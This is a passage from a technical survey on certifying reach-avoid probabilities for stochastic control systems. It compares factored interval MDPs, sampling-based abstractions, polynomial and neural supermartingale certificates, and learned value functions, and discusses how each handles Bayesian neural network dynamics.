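In a typical reach-avoid problem, the reach-avoid probability is close to 1 in one region and close to 0 in another. Small cells are most useful at the boundary between these regions. In an n-dimensional state space, this boundary generally has n − 1 dimensions, so it is a curve in two dimensions and a surface in three.

Suppose these cells need to be 1/m as wide as the state space in each direction. A uniform grid has $m^n$ cells, but covering the boundary takes only a constant multiple of $m^{n-1}$, so refinement at best makes a problem about as hard as a uniform grid with one variable fewer. For m = 35, ignoring the constant, this reduces the count from 1.5 million to about 43,000 with four state variables, and from 3 × 10¹⁸ to about 10¹⁷ with twelve.

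Noise reduces the saving further because it turns the boundary into a band in which the value changes gradually. Once the cells are much smaller than the band's thickness, their number again grows as $m^n$ times the fraction of the space that the band occupies. This fraction can also grow with the dimension. If the band extends inward from each edge of the safe set by 5% of the range, it covers 19% of the space in two dimensions, 34% in four and 72% in twelve.

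The number of large cells also grows quickly with dimension. If the easy regions need only four intervals per variable, a twelve-dimensional partition has about 17 million cells before any refinement.

Refinement can do much better if the value depends on only a few variables. The boundary is then parallel to the axes of the other variables, so an algorithm that splits in the right directions needs small intervals only in the few that affect the value. The puck has little of this structure, because whether it can avoid an obstacle depends on its position and velocity in both directions. Factored IMDPs exploit a different kind of structure, independence between variables.

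## Using independence between state variables

An ordinary ("flat") IMDP with m intervals per state variable stores a probability interval for every pair of cells, or $m^{2n}$ intervals per action. A factored IMDP needs far fewer if the noise acts on each variable separately. The probability of landing in a cell q′ with sides $I_1,\dots,I_n$ is then a product,

$$T(q' \mid x,u)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}T_i(I_i \mid x,u),$$

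where $T_i$ is the probability that variable i lands in its own interval. A system with this property has an orthogonal transition kernel. The condition restricts only the noise, so the next value of each variable may still depend on all the current variables and on the action.

For each source cell, the factored model stores m intervals for each of the n variables, or about $n\,m^{n+1}$ intervals across all source cells. The table shows the counts for m = 10 and one action.

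| State variables | Source cells | Intervals, flat | Intervals, factored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁵ |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 6 × 10⁷ |
| 8 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁹ |
| 12 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |

At 16 bytes per interval, 160 GB of memory can hold a flat model with five variables or a factored one with eight.

Running time improves much less, because there are still $m^n$ source cells and the backward calculation for each one still goes through all $m^n$ destination cells. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) gives a time per action and step on the order of $m^{2n}\log m$, which is only a factor of $n$ better than the $m^{2n}\log m^n$ for a flat IMDP.

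### Why the bounds get tighter

Mathiesen and colleagues call their model an orthogonally decoupled IMDP. It keeps the intervals for each variable separate because multiplying them into one interval per destination cell would lose information.

Suppose success depends only on the first variable, which lands in the right interval with probability 0.8 to 0.9. A second variable, irrelevant to success, lands in either of two intervals with probability 0.4 to 0.6 each. The probability of success is at least 0.8, and the factored model gives this bound however many irrelevant variables there are. But multiplying the probability intervals gives each of the two failing cells an upper bound of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the worst distribution has a failure probability of 0.24 and the bound on success drops to 0.76. With three irrelevant variables it drops to 0.65, and with five to 0.50.

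Using independence makes the worst case harder to calculate, because it now involves products of unknown probabilities. Mathiesen and colleagues handle one variable at a time, by fixing where the first n − 1 variables land, finding the worst distribution for the last one, and working back to the first. This lets the distribution of a later variable depend on where the earlier ones landed, so the result can be lower than the true worst case.

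For example, let two variables each land on the left with probability 0.4 to 0.6, and let success mean that both land on the same side. The true worst-case probability of success is 0.48. The variable-by-variable calculation gives a lower bound of 0.40, and multiplying the intervals gives 0.32. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that their variable-by-variable calculation is never worse than multiplying the intervals.

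*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) considers models that are finite from the start. It proves that the worst case always combines extreme distributions of the individual variables, so a program can find it by trying every combination. On an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, this search took 42 minutes and gave a value of 0.73. A McCormick relaxation, which replaces each product with four linear inequalities, gave the same value in 44 seconds. Multiplying the intervals took 6 seconds but gave only 0.65.

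### Results with up to seven variables

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with the flat IMDPs of Adams and colleagues on the same grids, using 12 processor cores and a horizon of 10 steps. The bounds in the table are averages over cells, and the times include building the model.

| System | Variables | Cells | Time, factored | Time, flat | Lower bound, factored | Lower bound, flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
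| Mixture of two linear systems | 2 | 1,600 | 0.08 s | 3.4 s | 0.411 | 0.366 |
| Car learned from data | 3 | 25,600 | 33 s | 6 min | 0.362 | 0.216 |
| Building temperature | 4 | 1,225 | 0.3 s | 8 s | 0.263 | 0.090 |
| Cart and pole, neural network | 4 | 192,000 | 13 min | 12 h | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 6 min | out of memory | 0.958 | – |
| Linear system | 7 | 2.1 million | 3.9 h | over 24 h | 0.952 | – |

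The seven-variable model used 2.3 GB of memory, whereas a flat one would have needed about 70 TB. However, the two largest systems are easy in other respects. They are linear and have no controller, and the task is only to stay inside a box. Each step multiplies every variable by 0.7 and subtracts a tenth of a neighbouring variable, which pulls the state back toward the middle. Eight intervals per variable are enough for such a system.

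The listed noise variance of 0.1 also does not fit these results. With that much noise, even a state reset to the center of the six-variable box before every step would stay inside for ten steps with probability at most 0.91, below the reported average of 0.958. The results do fit if 0.1 is the standard deviation, as in the five-variable experiment of Adams and colleagues.

The cart and pole is the only system in the table whose dynamics come from an ordinary neural network, with fixed weights and two hidden layers of 256 units. Factoring made the computation 54 times faster, but the upper bounds still average about 0.77, so they barely constrain the true probability. The grid was coarse, with each velocity cell 3.4 units wide.

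A factored model also needs a regular grid, so it cannot split only the cells that matter. Mathiesen and colleagues ran the car without refinement for this reason.

### Factored models built from samples

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds the intervals from observed transitions when the dynamics are unknown. Each observation shows where one state went under one draw of the noise. The method uses known limits on how quickly the dynamics change across a cell to turn this observation into a box that contains the successors of every state in the cell under the same noise.

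The algorithm then counts boxes. In a flat model, a box raises the lower bound for a destination cell only if it fits inside that cell in every dimension. In a factored model, a box raises the lower bound for an interval in one dimension if it fits inside that interval. The table shows the certified probability of completing the task from one initial state, at 95% confidence.

| System | Variables | Samples per cell and action | Flat | Factored |
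| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.494 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.268 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 25,000 | 0.861 | 0.922 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 1,000 | out of memory | 0.502 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 25,000 | out of memory | 0.868 |

The abstract gives the largest improvement as 25 percentage points, but the improvement for the unicycle with 1,000 samples was 26.7 points. The advantage shrinks with more data.

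For the planar robot, factoring cut the memory from 80 GB to 3.4 GB, a factor of nearly 24. The formulas predict a factor of $m^{n-1}/n = 30^3/4 = 6{,}750$. The actual saving is much smaller because both programs store only the transitions that can occur, and the robot moves only a short distance per step, so the flat model has few of them.

The factored model has fewer probabilities to estimate, so each can take a larger share of the permitted 5% error. For the planar robot, this reduces the number of samples needed for an interval of a given width by only about 27%, according to Nazeri and colleagues' formula. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from checking one dimension at a time.

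The robot example has 810,000 cells and nine actions, so taking 25,000 samples for each cell-action pair requires 182 billion transitions. Only a simulator could supply that many. A BNN is a simulator, so the amount of data would be less of an obstacle for BNN dynamics, but the independence assumption is a bigger obstacle.

### What shared weights do to independence

For one fixed weight vector, the BNN model has an orthogonal kernel, because the network predicts a single point and the noise is independent across coordinates. Averaging over the weights usually destroys this property. Two outputs that depend on the same uncertain weight move together, and their covariance is

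$$\operatorname{Cov}(x'_1,x'_2)=\operatorname{Cov}_{w}\big(f^w_1(x,u),\,f^w_2(x,u)\big).$$

In a network with one hidden layer, all outputs use the same hidden units, so an error in a first-layer weight can shift every predicted variable at once. The noise adds no dependence between the predicted variables.

Suppose two state variables share a single weight w that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each variable's next value is w plus its own noise, with standard deviation 0.5. Each variable is positive with probability 0.977 if w = +1 and 0.023 if w = −1. The table shows the probabilities that the two signs agree or differ, along with the values given by three ways of factoring them.

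| Calculation | Signs differ | Signs agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True probability | 0.044 | 0.956 |
| Average each variable over w, then multiply | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One factored model whose intervals cover both weights | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| One factored model per weight, then average | 0.044 | 0.956 |

Averaging before multiplying is unsafe. Each variable is positive half the time, so multiplying the averages gives a probability of 0.5 that the signs differ, more than ten times the true probability. If the goal required different signs, 0.5 would not be a valid lower bound.

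A single model that covers both weights gives a valid bound because its set of product distributions contains the distribution for each weight, and the average of several success probabilities cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The set does not need to contain the averaged distribution, so the bound holds even though Nazeri and colleagues prove that no set of product distributions can contain a dependent one.

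Covering every weight also makes the bound valid when the system keeps one weight vector for the whole trajectory, since the bound holds for each vector separately. However, the bound ignores how likely each weight is and assumes the worst case at every step, which is why the table has 0.044 where the true probability is 0.956. A Gaussian posterior would again require a very wide weight box.

### Factoring a Bayesian network

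Mathiesen, Schnitzer, Nazeri and their colleagues did not include a BNN in their benchmarks, so the support for each option below comes from related systems and arithmetic.

**A mixture of factored models** keeps one factored model per weight vector, as in the last row of the table. Mathiesen and colleagues developed it for noise whose distribution is a weighted sum of Gaussians. They calculate a lower bound for each component and combine the bounds using the least favourable mixing weights the model allows. With 500 sampled networks, each mixing weight is exactly 1/500, so the combination is a plain average.

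Their only test of a mixture had two linear components and two variables. The running times of their other experiments suggest that the four-variable puck is feasible. On the puck's grid of 30,625 cells, building the models for 500 networks would take under three hours on 12 cores, and 50 backward steps would take another two to five hours. The noise is the same everywhere, so the program could store just the range of predictions for each cell and network, about 1 GB in total, and recompute the intervals as needed.

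Like an ordinary IMDP, this model would not need the noise factor $\eta^n$. The standard BNN method stores no transition intervals, so it would not benefit from the saving in memory. The mixture also would not scale to many more state dimensions. The six-variable puck has 175 times as many cells and about 30,000 times as many pairs of cells, so the backward steps would take 7 to 17 years. Skipping destinations that a single step is very unlikely to reach, and counting them as failures, would shorten this considerably but not reduce the number of source cells.

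A Gaussian posterior would need weight boxes in place of sampled vectors, so the difficulty of covering hundreds of weights would remain.

**Keeping joint outcomes together.** Set-valued MDPs, which keep the pieces of the disturbance separate, do not require independence. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) tested them on the temperatures of two, three and four rooms under a fixed controller. With four rooms, the average lower bound rose from 0.857 for an IMDP to 0.975, while memory use rose from 0.20 to 0.54 GB and the time to compute the bounds rose from 1.1 to 6.8 minutes.

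They divided the noise into 16 pieces for two rooms, 64 for three and 256 for four, plus one piece for the tails, so the number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of rooms. A mixture of factored models avoids this for a BNN, because only the weights must be divided into pieces and the product form handles the noise.

If each state variable has its own network, with independent priors and noise, the posteriors are also independent. The next-state distribution for fresh draws is then exactly a product of the variables' distributions, so a single factored model is enough, and a program can safely average each variable over its own weights before multiplying. The puck would need four networks with 401 weights each instead of one with 554, but the weight boxes for each variable would involve only 401 weights.

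The sampling method of Nazeri and colleagues would also apply if we could bound how quickly each sampled network's output changes across a cell. The guarantee would then be statistical.

Separate networks cannot share information between state variables. If the puck's mass is uncertain, the errors in the two directions are related, because a heavier puck responds less in both, but separate networks treat them as unrelated. They also cannot learn common features from the same data. In the example with two signs, 0.5 would be the correct answer if the weights were separate, but that would be a different model.

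**Uncertainty only in the last layer.** A less drastic change is to fix the hidden layers and keep a posterior only over the output weights. Let h(x,u) be the vector of hidden activations, with a constant 1 added for the bias. If the output weights for variable i have posterior mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, its next value is Gaussian with

$$\text{mean } \mu_i^{\mathsf T}h(x,u),\qquad \text{variance } h(x,u)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_i\,h(x,u)+\sigma^2 .$$

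If the priors for the different outputs are independent, the state variables are again independent. The model then fits the Gaussian case of Mathiesen and colleagues and needs no weight boxes or sampling. Their car example uses a closely related model, a Gaussian process whose inputs first pass through a neural network with fixed weights.

This is the most promising of the five options for certification, but the model leaves out uncertainty about the hidden features and may be overconfident far from its training data.

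**Sparse dependence.** The next value of a variable often depends on only a few of the current ones. The planar robot's motion along one axis depends on its position and velocity along that axis and on one of the two accelerations. With each variable divided into 30 intervals, using only these dependencies would shrink the factored tables for one action from 97 million probability intervals to 108,000. Nazeri and colleagues leave this reduction to future work, although they cite earlier methods that exploit sparse dependence when the dynamics are known.

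An ordinary BNN connects every input to every output, so a designer would have to remove connections before training. Bound propagation would then need to cover only the combinations of variables that affect each output, but the model could not learn a coupling that the designer had overlooked.

The table of values would not shrink in the same way, because the puck's chance of success still depends on all four variables. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, point out that the time to solve a factored model exactly can grow exponentially even when the model is compact. They approximate the value function by a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a few variables. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fitting values in this way gives no formal bound on a policy's performance, so a certificate would also need a check that the fitted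 function never exceeds the true value.

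## Replacing the partition with an optimised or learned function

A fitted function gives a guaranteed lower bound on the reach-avoid probability if it never exceeds the true probability at any state. This can be checked without knowing the true probability, because a function that satisfies a few inequalities relating each state to the next cannot exceed it. The bound therefore does not need a table of cells. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) contrasts such functions, called certificates, with finite models, which tend to become too large. The difficulty with a certificate is finding the function and proving the inequalities at every state.

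### From one-step inequalities to a bound

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, derive such inequalities from the same backward recursion that the table method uses. Let $W_i(x)$ be the reach-avoid probability from x with i steps left, so that $W_N = V_0$. Let S be the safe set outside the goal G, and U the unsafe region. A certificate is a function $R(x,i)$ with non-negative constants $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ and γ such that

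$$R(x,i) \le 1+\alpha_i \;\text{ in } G, \qquad R(x,i)\le \alpha_i \;\text{ in } U, \qquad R(x,0)\le\alpha_0 \;\text{ in } S,$$

$$R(x,i)\le \mathbb E\big[R(x',i-1)\mid x\big]-\alpha_{i-1}+\alpha_i+\beta_i \;\text{ in } S \text{ for } i\ge 1,$$

and $R(x,N)\ge\gamma$ at every initial state. Here x′ is the next state, and the expectation covers all the randomness in one step. Mazouz and colleagues also require R to be non-negative.

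These conditions imply that $W_i(x) \ge R(x,i)-\alpha_i-\sum_{j\le i}\beta_j$ everywhere. With no steps left, $W_0$ is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the first three conditions keep $R(x,0)-\alpha_0$ at or below these values. Suppose the claim holds with i − 1 steps left. In the goal and the unsafe region, the first two conditions give it for i directly. For a state in S,

$$W_i(x)=\mathbb E[W_{i-1}(x')]\ge \mathbb E[R(x',i-1)]-\alpha_{i-1}-\sum_{j<i}\beta_j\ge R(x,i)-\alpha_i-\sum_{j\le i}\beta_j .$$

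By induction, the reach-avoid probability from every initial state is at least

$$\gamma-\Big(\alpha_N+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i\Big).$$

The earlier example with distances to the goal shows what this can gain. Each step brought the system 1.5 units closer with probability 0.9 and 0.5 units closer with probability 0.1, and the table method certified only 0.349 for cell 10 within ten steps. Let d be the distance and try

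$$R(d,i)=1-\frac{9^{d}}{15^{i}} .$$

A fast step divides $9^d$ by 27 and a slow step divides it by 3, so its expected value after one step is exactly 1/15 of its current value. The one-step condition therefore holds with equality, and every α and β is 0. From a distance of 10, the bound is 0.994 for ten steps and 0.99997 for twelve. The bound loses nothing to rounding because both sides of the inequality vary smoothly with d, and no step has to carry the system out of a cell. This R is negative far from the goal, but the proof does not require R to be non-negative.

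### One function for all time steps

A single function R(x) is simpler to find. Mazouz and colleagues require $R\le 1+\alpha$ in the goal, $R\le\alpha$ in the unsafe region, $R(x)\le\mathbb E[R(x')]+\beta$ in S, and $R\ge\gamma$ at the initial states. They state the bound

$$\gamma-\alpha-N\beta .$$

The inductive step from i − 1 to i works as before, but the base case fails. With no steps left, the true value in S is 0, but no condition requires R ≤ α there. In the distance example, which has no unsafe states, the constant function R = 1 meets every condition with α = β = 0 and γ = 1. The formula then gives a probability of 1 for arriving within one step from a distance of 10, although arriving that quickly is impossible.

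An extra term repairs the bound. Let B be the largest value of R in S, and let $r_i(x)$ be the probability that the system is still in S after i steps, having neither arrived nor failed. The same induction proves

$$W_i(x)\ge R(x)-\alpha-i\beta-(B-\alpha)\,r_i(x).$$

For i = 0 and a state in S, the right-hand side is R(x) − B, which is at most 0 as required. For later steps, $r_i$ is the average of $r_{i-1}$ over next states, so it passes through the recursion unchanged. The stated bound is therefore nearly right when almost every trajectory has finished by time N, but it can be badly wrong when many have not.

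Each step lowers the bound by β, and these losses add up as in the union bound. If a user accepts a total loss of 0.05 over fifty steps, β can be at most 0.001. With β = 0 there is no such loss, and a longer horizon only improves the bound, because $r_N$ shrinks. If the noise is Gaussian and S is bounded, the system leaves S at each step with at least a fixed positive probability, so $r_N$ tends to 0 and the infinite-horizon bound is γ − α.

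β can be 0 only if R does not decrease on average from any state in S. The infinite-horizon value function has this property because it equals its own expected next value. An approximation needs a margin for error, which exists only where the policy makes progress toward the goal on average.

The single-function certificate of Chen and colleagues avoids the gap in the proof. They require R to be at most 0 outside the goal and at most 1 inside it, which makes the induction valid from the start. In S they require $\mathbb E[R(x')]\ge aR(x)+\beta$ for some a > 0, and the bound is

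$$a^{N}R(x)+\beta\,(1+a+\dots+a^{N-1}).$$

This expression must also be at most 0 in the unsafe region and at most 1 in the goal. At any fixed state it only rises or only falls as the number of steps grows, so checking it at 0 and N steps covers every number of steps in between. A system that never moves now correctly gets a bound of at most 0.

### Polynomial certificates

If the dynamics and R are polynomials, a computer can search for R directly. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative, so each inequality holds if the difference between its two sides has this form. Searching for an R that meets this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation over matrices that standard solvers can handle.

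The amount of computation depends on the number of monomials in the polynomial rather than the number of cells in a grid. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has $\binom{n+d}{d}$ monomials, so one of degree 4 has 70 in four variables, 1,001 in ten and 23,751 in twenty-five. Mazouz and colleagues estimate that computation grows as the cube of this number, so going from four variables to ten multiplies it by about 2,900. The same increase would multiply the number of cells in a grid with 35 intervals per variable by 1.8 billion.

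Their estimate is somewhat pessimistic for linear dynamics, because a sum-of-squares test only requires a matrix with one row per monomial of up to half the degree. For degree 4, the matrix has 15, 66 and 351 rows respectively. But the inequality contains R evaluated at the next state, so dynamics of degree 3 turn a certificate of degree 4 into a polynomial of degree 12. The matrix then has 210, 8,008 and 736,281 rows.

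Using a separate function for each of $N$ time steps multiplies the estimated work by $(N+1)^3$, or about 133,000 for fifty steps. Measured times for a three-variable aircraft model fit this growth: 59 seconds for 10 steps, 263 for 20 and 1,124 for 30. Mazouz and colleagues suggest splitting the optimisation program into smaller ones. Each function depends only on the one before it, so solving for them in turn could make the work grow linearly with $N$.

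The table shows results for fixed controllers on an eight-core machine.

| System | Variables | Steps | One function: degree, bound, time | One per step: degree, bound, time | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear contraction | 2 | 10 | 24, 0.93, 77 s | 16, 0.94, 72 s | 0.96 |
| Aircraft, linear | 3 | 30 | 24, 0.70, 7 min | 6, 0.99, 19 min | 0.99 |
| Room temperatures | 2 | 10 | 12, 0.57, 7 min | 8, 0.81, 8 min | 0.85 |
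| Room temperatures | 3 | 10 | 8, 0.05, 86 min | 6, 0.74, 100 min | 0.82 |

Separate functions give better bounds at lower degrees, and this matters more as variables are added. Going from three variables to six increases the number of monomials from 2,925 to 593,775 for a polynomial of degree 24, but only from 84 to 924 for one of degree 6. Still, the largest systems in these experiments have only three variables, one fewer than the BNN puck.

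Some of the reported bounds are doubtful. In a one-dimensional example, the next state is 0.75x plus Gaussian noise, the system starts between 1.8 and 1.9, and the goal runs from 0.7 to 1. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, about 9% of trajectories jump past the goal to states below 0.7. The true reach-avoid probability is then about 0.91, but Mazouz and colleagues report bounds of 0.98 to 1.0. The listed unsafe set covers only 3.0 to 3.3, so R has no constraint at states below 0.7.

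If the unsafe set covered all other states, only a constant polynomial could meet the conditions, because a polynomial that is non-negative everywhere and stays below a fixed limit outside a bounded region must be constant. A constant gives no useful bound. Dropping the non-negativity condition removes this problem, because R can then decrease without limit far from the safe set. It also makes α unnecessary, since subtracting $\alpha_i$ from $R(x,i)$ gives an equally good certificate. Chen and colleagues already omit both the non-negativity condition and α.

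The aircraft results contain another inconsistency. Mazouz and colleagues report an infinite-horizon bound of 0.98 using a certificate built from ten time steps, and the certificate's conditions prove that bound for success within eleven steps. A 20-step certificate of the same degree could reproduce the bound if it were set to 0 for the extra steps, but the reported 20-step bound is 0.82. The solver may have stopped short of the optimum, or the code may differ from the printed conditions.

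Mazouz and colleagues also search for a linear controller and a certificate together. Their two-dimensional example succeeds in 19% of simulations without control. With the controller, they report a 95% success rate in simulation and a bound of 93%. However, one of the conditions for this search, as printed, requires the one-step inequality to hold for at least one state, when it must hold for all of them. Certifying the finished controller separately would settle whether the bounds are right.

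A BNN does not fit this approach directly, because its activation functions are not polynomials. Mazouz and colleagues propose approximating non-polynomial dynamics piece by piece, but the pieces would again partition the state space.

### Neural supermartingales

A neural network can represent certificates that would need a polynomial of very high degree. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale for this purpose. For a target probability p, it is a continuous function C that satisfies four conditions:

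- C is never negative.
- C is at most 1 at every initial state.
- C is at least λ = 1/(1−p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever C is at most λ, its expected next value is at least ε lower, for some ε > 0.

For p = 0.9, C must rise from at most 1 to at least 10 before a trajectory can fail. Since C falls on average, an inequality for supermartingales limits the probability of this rise to 1/10. Because ε must be positive, the system cannot stay forever between the goal and the unsafe region. Setting $R = 1-(1-p)C$ gives a certificate of the previous kind with α = β = 0, and the decrease by ε fills the gap in the single-function proof.

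Žikelić and colleagues prove this for an infinite horizon. A small extension of the argument gives a finite one. Stop each trajectory when it reaches the goal or when C reaches λ. Since C starts at no more than 1 and loses ε on average per step until then,

$$\lambda\,\Pr[C\text{ reaches }\lambda\text{ first}]+\varepsilon N\,\Pr[\text{undecided after }N\text{ steps}]\le 1 .$$

The probability of not succeeding within $N$ steps is therefore at most the larger of $1-p$ and $1/(\varepsilon N)$, so the certificate proves the full probability $p$ for any horizon of at least $1/(\varepsilon(1-p))$ steps.

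This conversion is loose. If the system takes 50 steps on average to reach the goal, ε can be at most 0.02, because C can decrease by at most 1 in total. For p = 0.9, the argument then guarantees success within 500 steps, ten times the average.

A program searches for C by alternating between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains two networks, one for C and one for the policy, to satisfy the conditions at a finite set of states. The verifier then tries to prove that the conditions hold everywhere. If it finds states where the proof fails, the learner adds them to the training set and retrains the networks. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes this procedure as the state of the art for such certificates.

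With a limit of three hours per run, Žikelić and colleagues certified probabilities of 93.3% for a two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. When they started from poorly trained policies, training only C with the policy fixed failed on all three tasks, but training both together certified 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on the collision-avoidance task. The method can therefore depend on adjusting the controller, which is not always possible when an engineer wants to certify an existing one.

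### How the check brings the grid back

The verifier can only examine finitely many states. Žikelić and colleagues place a mesh over the state space, so that every state lies within a distance τ of some mesh point, measured as the sum of the differences in all coordinates. At each mesh point they require a larger decrease,

$$\mathbb E[C(\tilde x')] < C(\tilde x)-\tau K,\qquad K=L_C\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big).$$

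The Lipschitz constants $L_C$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the certificate, the dynamics and the policy can change with their inputs. Between mesh points, the gap between the two sides of the original inequality can shrink by at most τK, so if the stricter test holds at every mesh point, the original inequality holds at every state.

The decrease available at a mesh point must exceed τK, so a small ε requires a fine mesh. For p = 0.9, C must rise by at least 9 between the initial and the unsafe states. If these sets of states are one unit apart, $L_C$ is at least 9, and with $L_f = L_\pi = 1$, K is at least 27. The fifty-step system with ε = 0.02 then needs τ below 0.00074. Because τ limits the total distance across all n coordinates, each mesh cell can be at most 2τ/n wide. The middle column of the table gives the number of cells for a state space with sides of length 1.

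| State variables | Mesh cells for C | Mesh cells for ln C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.8 million | 19,000 |
| 4 | 5 × 10¹³ | 5.8 billion |
| 6 | 4 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

A longer route to the goal makes this worse, because doubling the number of steps halves ε and so multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$. This way of checking the certificate requires a partition even though the certificate itself does not.

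Training with a penalty for large Lipschitz constants can make the check easier, because it lets the verifier use a coarser mesh. Žikelić and colleagues use such a penalty, as does *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023).

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a network to represent the logarithm of C. For p = 0.9999, C must rise by 9,999 between the initial and unsafe states, but its logarithm must rise by only 9.2. In their worked example, this allows a mesh more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. The logarithm can also keep falling below 0, so the decrease per step need not shrink as the route gets longer. The last column of the table assumes a decrease of 0.05 per step and the same formula for K. Its counts are far smaller but still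 grow exponentially.

Badings and colleagues also tighten the Lipschitz constants by weighting a layer's units differently and by treating the ReLU function as the average of the identity and the absolute value. For a small example network, the estimated constant falls from 10 to 4. Their verifier refines the mesh only where the check fails, and it stops refining as soon as a mesh point violates the conditions, since a finer mesh could not help. With these changes, they certify probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

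Both supermartingale methods handle noise by dividing its range into intervals and bounding C on each. Badings and colleagues assume bounded noise, while Žikelić and colleagues also allow independent noise in each coordinate. Gaussian tails need not be a serious obstacle, because replacing C by λ wherever it exceeds λ preserves the conditions, and noise outside the examined range then adds at most λ times its probability to the expected value. For p = 0.9 and a tail probability of one in a million, that is 0.00001, which a decrease of 0.02 more than offsets. The tails then do not weaken the final bound, unlike the factor $\eta^n$ in the table method.

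### Faster checks for systems without noise

Linear bound propagation replaces global Lipschitz constants with bounds fitted to each region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) encloses a certificate network, its gradient and the dynamics between linear functions. It splits the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and divides a simplex further only when its bounds are inconclusive.

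On one benchmark, a certificate with two layers of 64 units took 1.7 seconds to verify, compared with 635 seconds for a solver that reasons about the exact formulas. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds, and the solver timed out on this network. The hardest case took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

These experiments test safety in continuous time, without noise. Vertovec and colleagues note that earlier work applied linear bound propagation to safety certificates for stochastic systems in discrete time, and they leave reach-avoid properties to future research. The technique could in principle handle expected values, but the verifier would have to bound an average over next states instead of a derivative at the current state.

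*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and checking. Its training loss uses enclosures of whole sets of states instead of sampled points, so a loss of zero proves the certificate valid. The method solved all 13 benchmarks, which have up to nine state variables, in all ten runs. On an eight-variable linear system, it took an average of 1.0 second. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs.

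These are the highest-dimensional neural certificates among the results here, but the systems are deterministic and the property is safety. The main inequality therefore only has to hold on the surface where the certificate equals zero, since a trajectory must cross this surface to become unsafe. A random step can jump across any surface, so a stochastic certificate must satisfy its inequality throughout the region the system may visit. Even in the deterministic case, the time per training iteration grows with the number of sets needed to enclose the surface, and this number may increase quickly for complicated certificates in many dimensions.

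### Learned values without a proof

Reinforcement learning can estimate reach-avoid probabilities for much larger systems because it does not check that the learned function is a valid lower bound. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a value function by an equation with a discount factor ρ < 1 and proves that its exact solution gives a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. Training only approximates that solution, so the learned values can exceed the true probability at some states.

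Discounting also makes the exact bound conservative. An arrival after T steps has weight $\rho^T$, so for ρ = 0.99 the weight is 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.13 after 200. To compensate, Pan and colleagues divide by an estimate of the average weight. They present the result as a practical surrogate objective, and it carries no guarantee. Their trained policies had high success rates in robot simulations, but these rates are not certified bounds.

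A learned value function v can still serve as a candidate certificate. Suppose a verifier proves that v is at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 in the unsafe region, and that $v(x)\le\rho\,\mathbb E[v(x')]$ everywhere in S. Applying the inequality repeatedly then shows that v is a lower bound on the infinite-horizon reach-avoid probability, because discounting shrinks the contribution of trajectories that have reached neither region to zero. If v never exceeds 1, stopping after N steps lowers the bound by at most $\rho^N$. The bound holds however v was trained, but the verification problem is unchanged.

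### Certificates for a Bayesian network

The closest certificate result for BNNs concerns controllers rather than dynamics. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) consider a known deterministic system controlled by a BNN. They compute a set of safe weights and train an ordinary neural network as a safety certificate for the whole set. The controller then rejects any sampled weights outside the set, which guarantees safety over an infinite horizon.

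Rejecting weights is acceptable for a controller because the designer decides which actions it may take. In a dynamics model, the unlikely weights describe ways the real system might behave, so they count as possible failures in a proof. The chance of drawing weights outside the certified set adds up over the steps if the model draws new weights at each one, but counts only once if the system keeps one weight vector for the whole trajectory. Keeping one vector is the more realistic convention, and a certificate that holds for every weight vector in the set would suit it well if the set can contain enough of the posterior.

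For fresh draws, a certificate should average over the weights instead of requiring all of them to work. The condition to prove at every state in S is

$$R(x)\le\int\!\!\int R\big(f^{w}(x,\pi(x))+v\big)\,p(v)\,dv\;p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw+\beta .$$

A proof needs a sound lower bound on the right-hand side that covers the posterior and the noise together and holds throughout a region of states. The certificate methods above do not provide one that is practical for a BNN.

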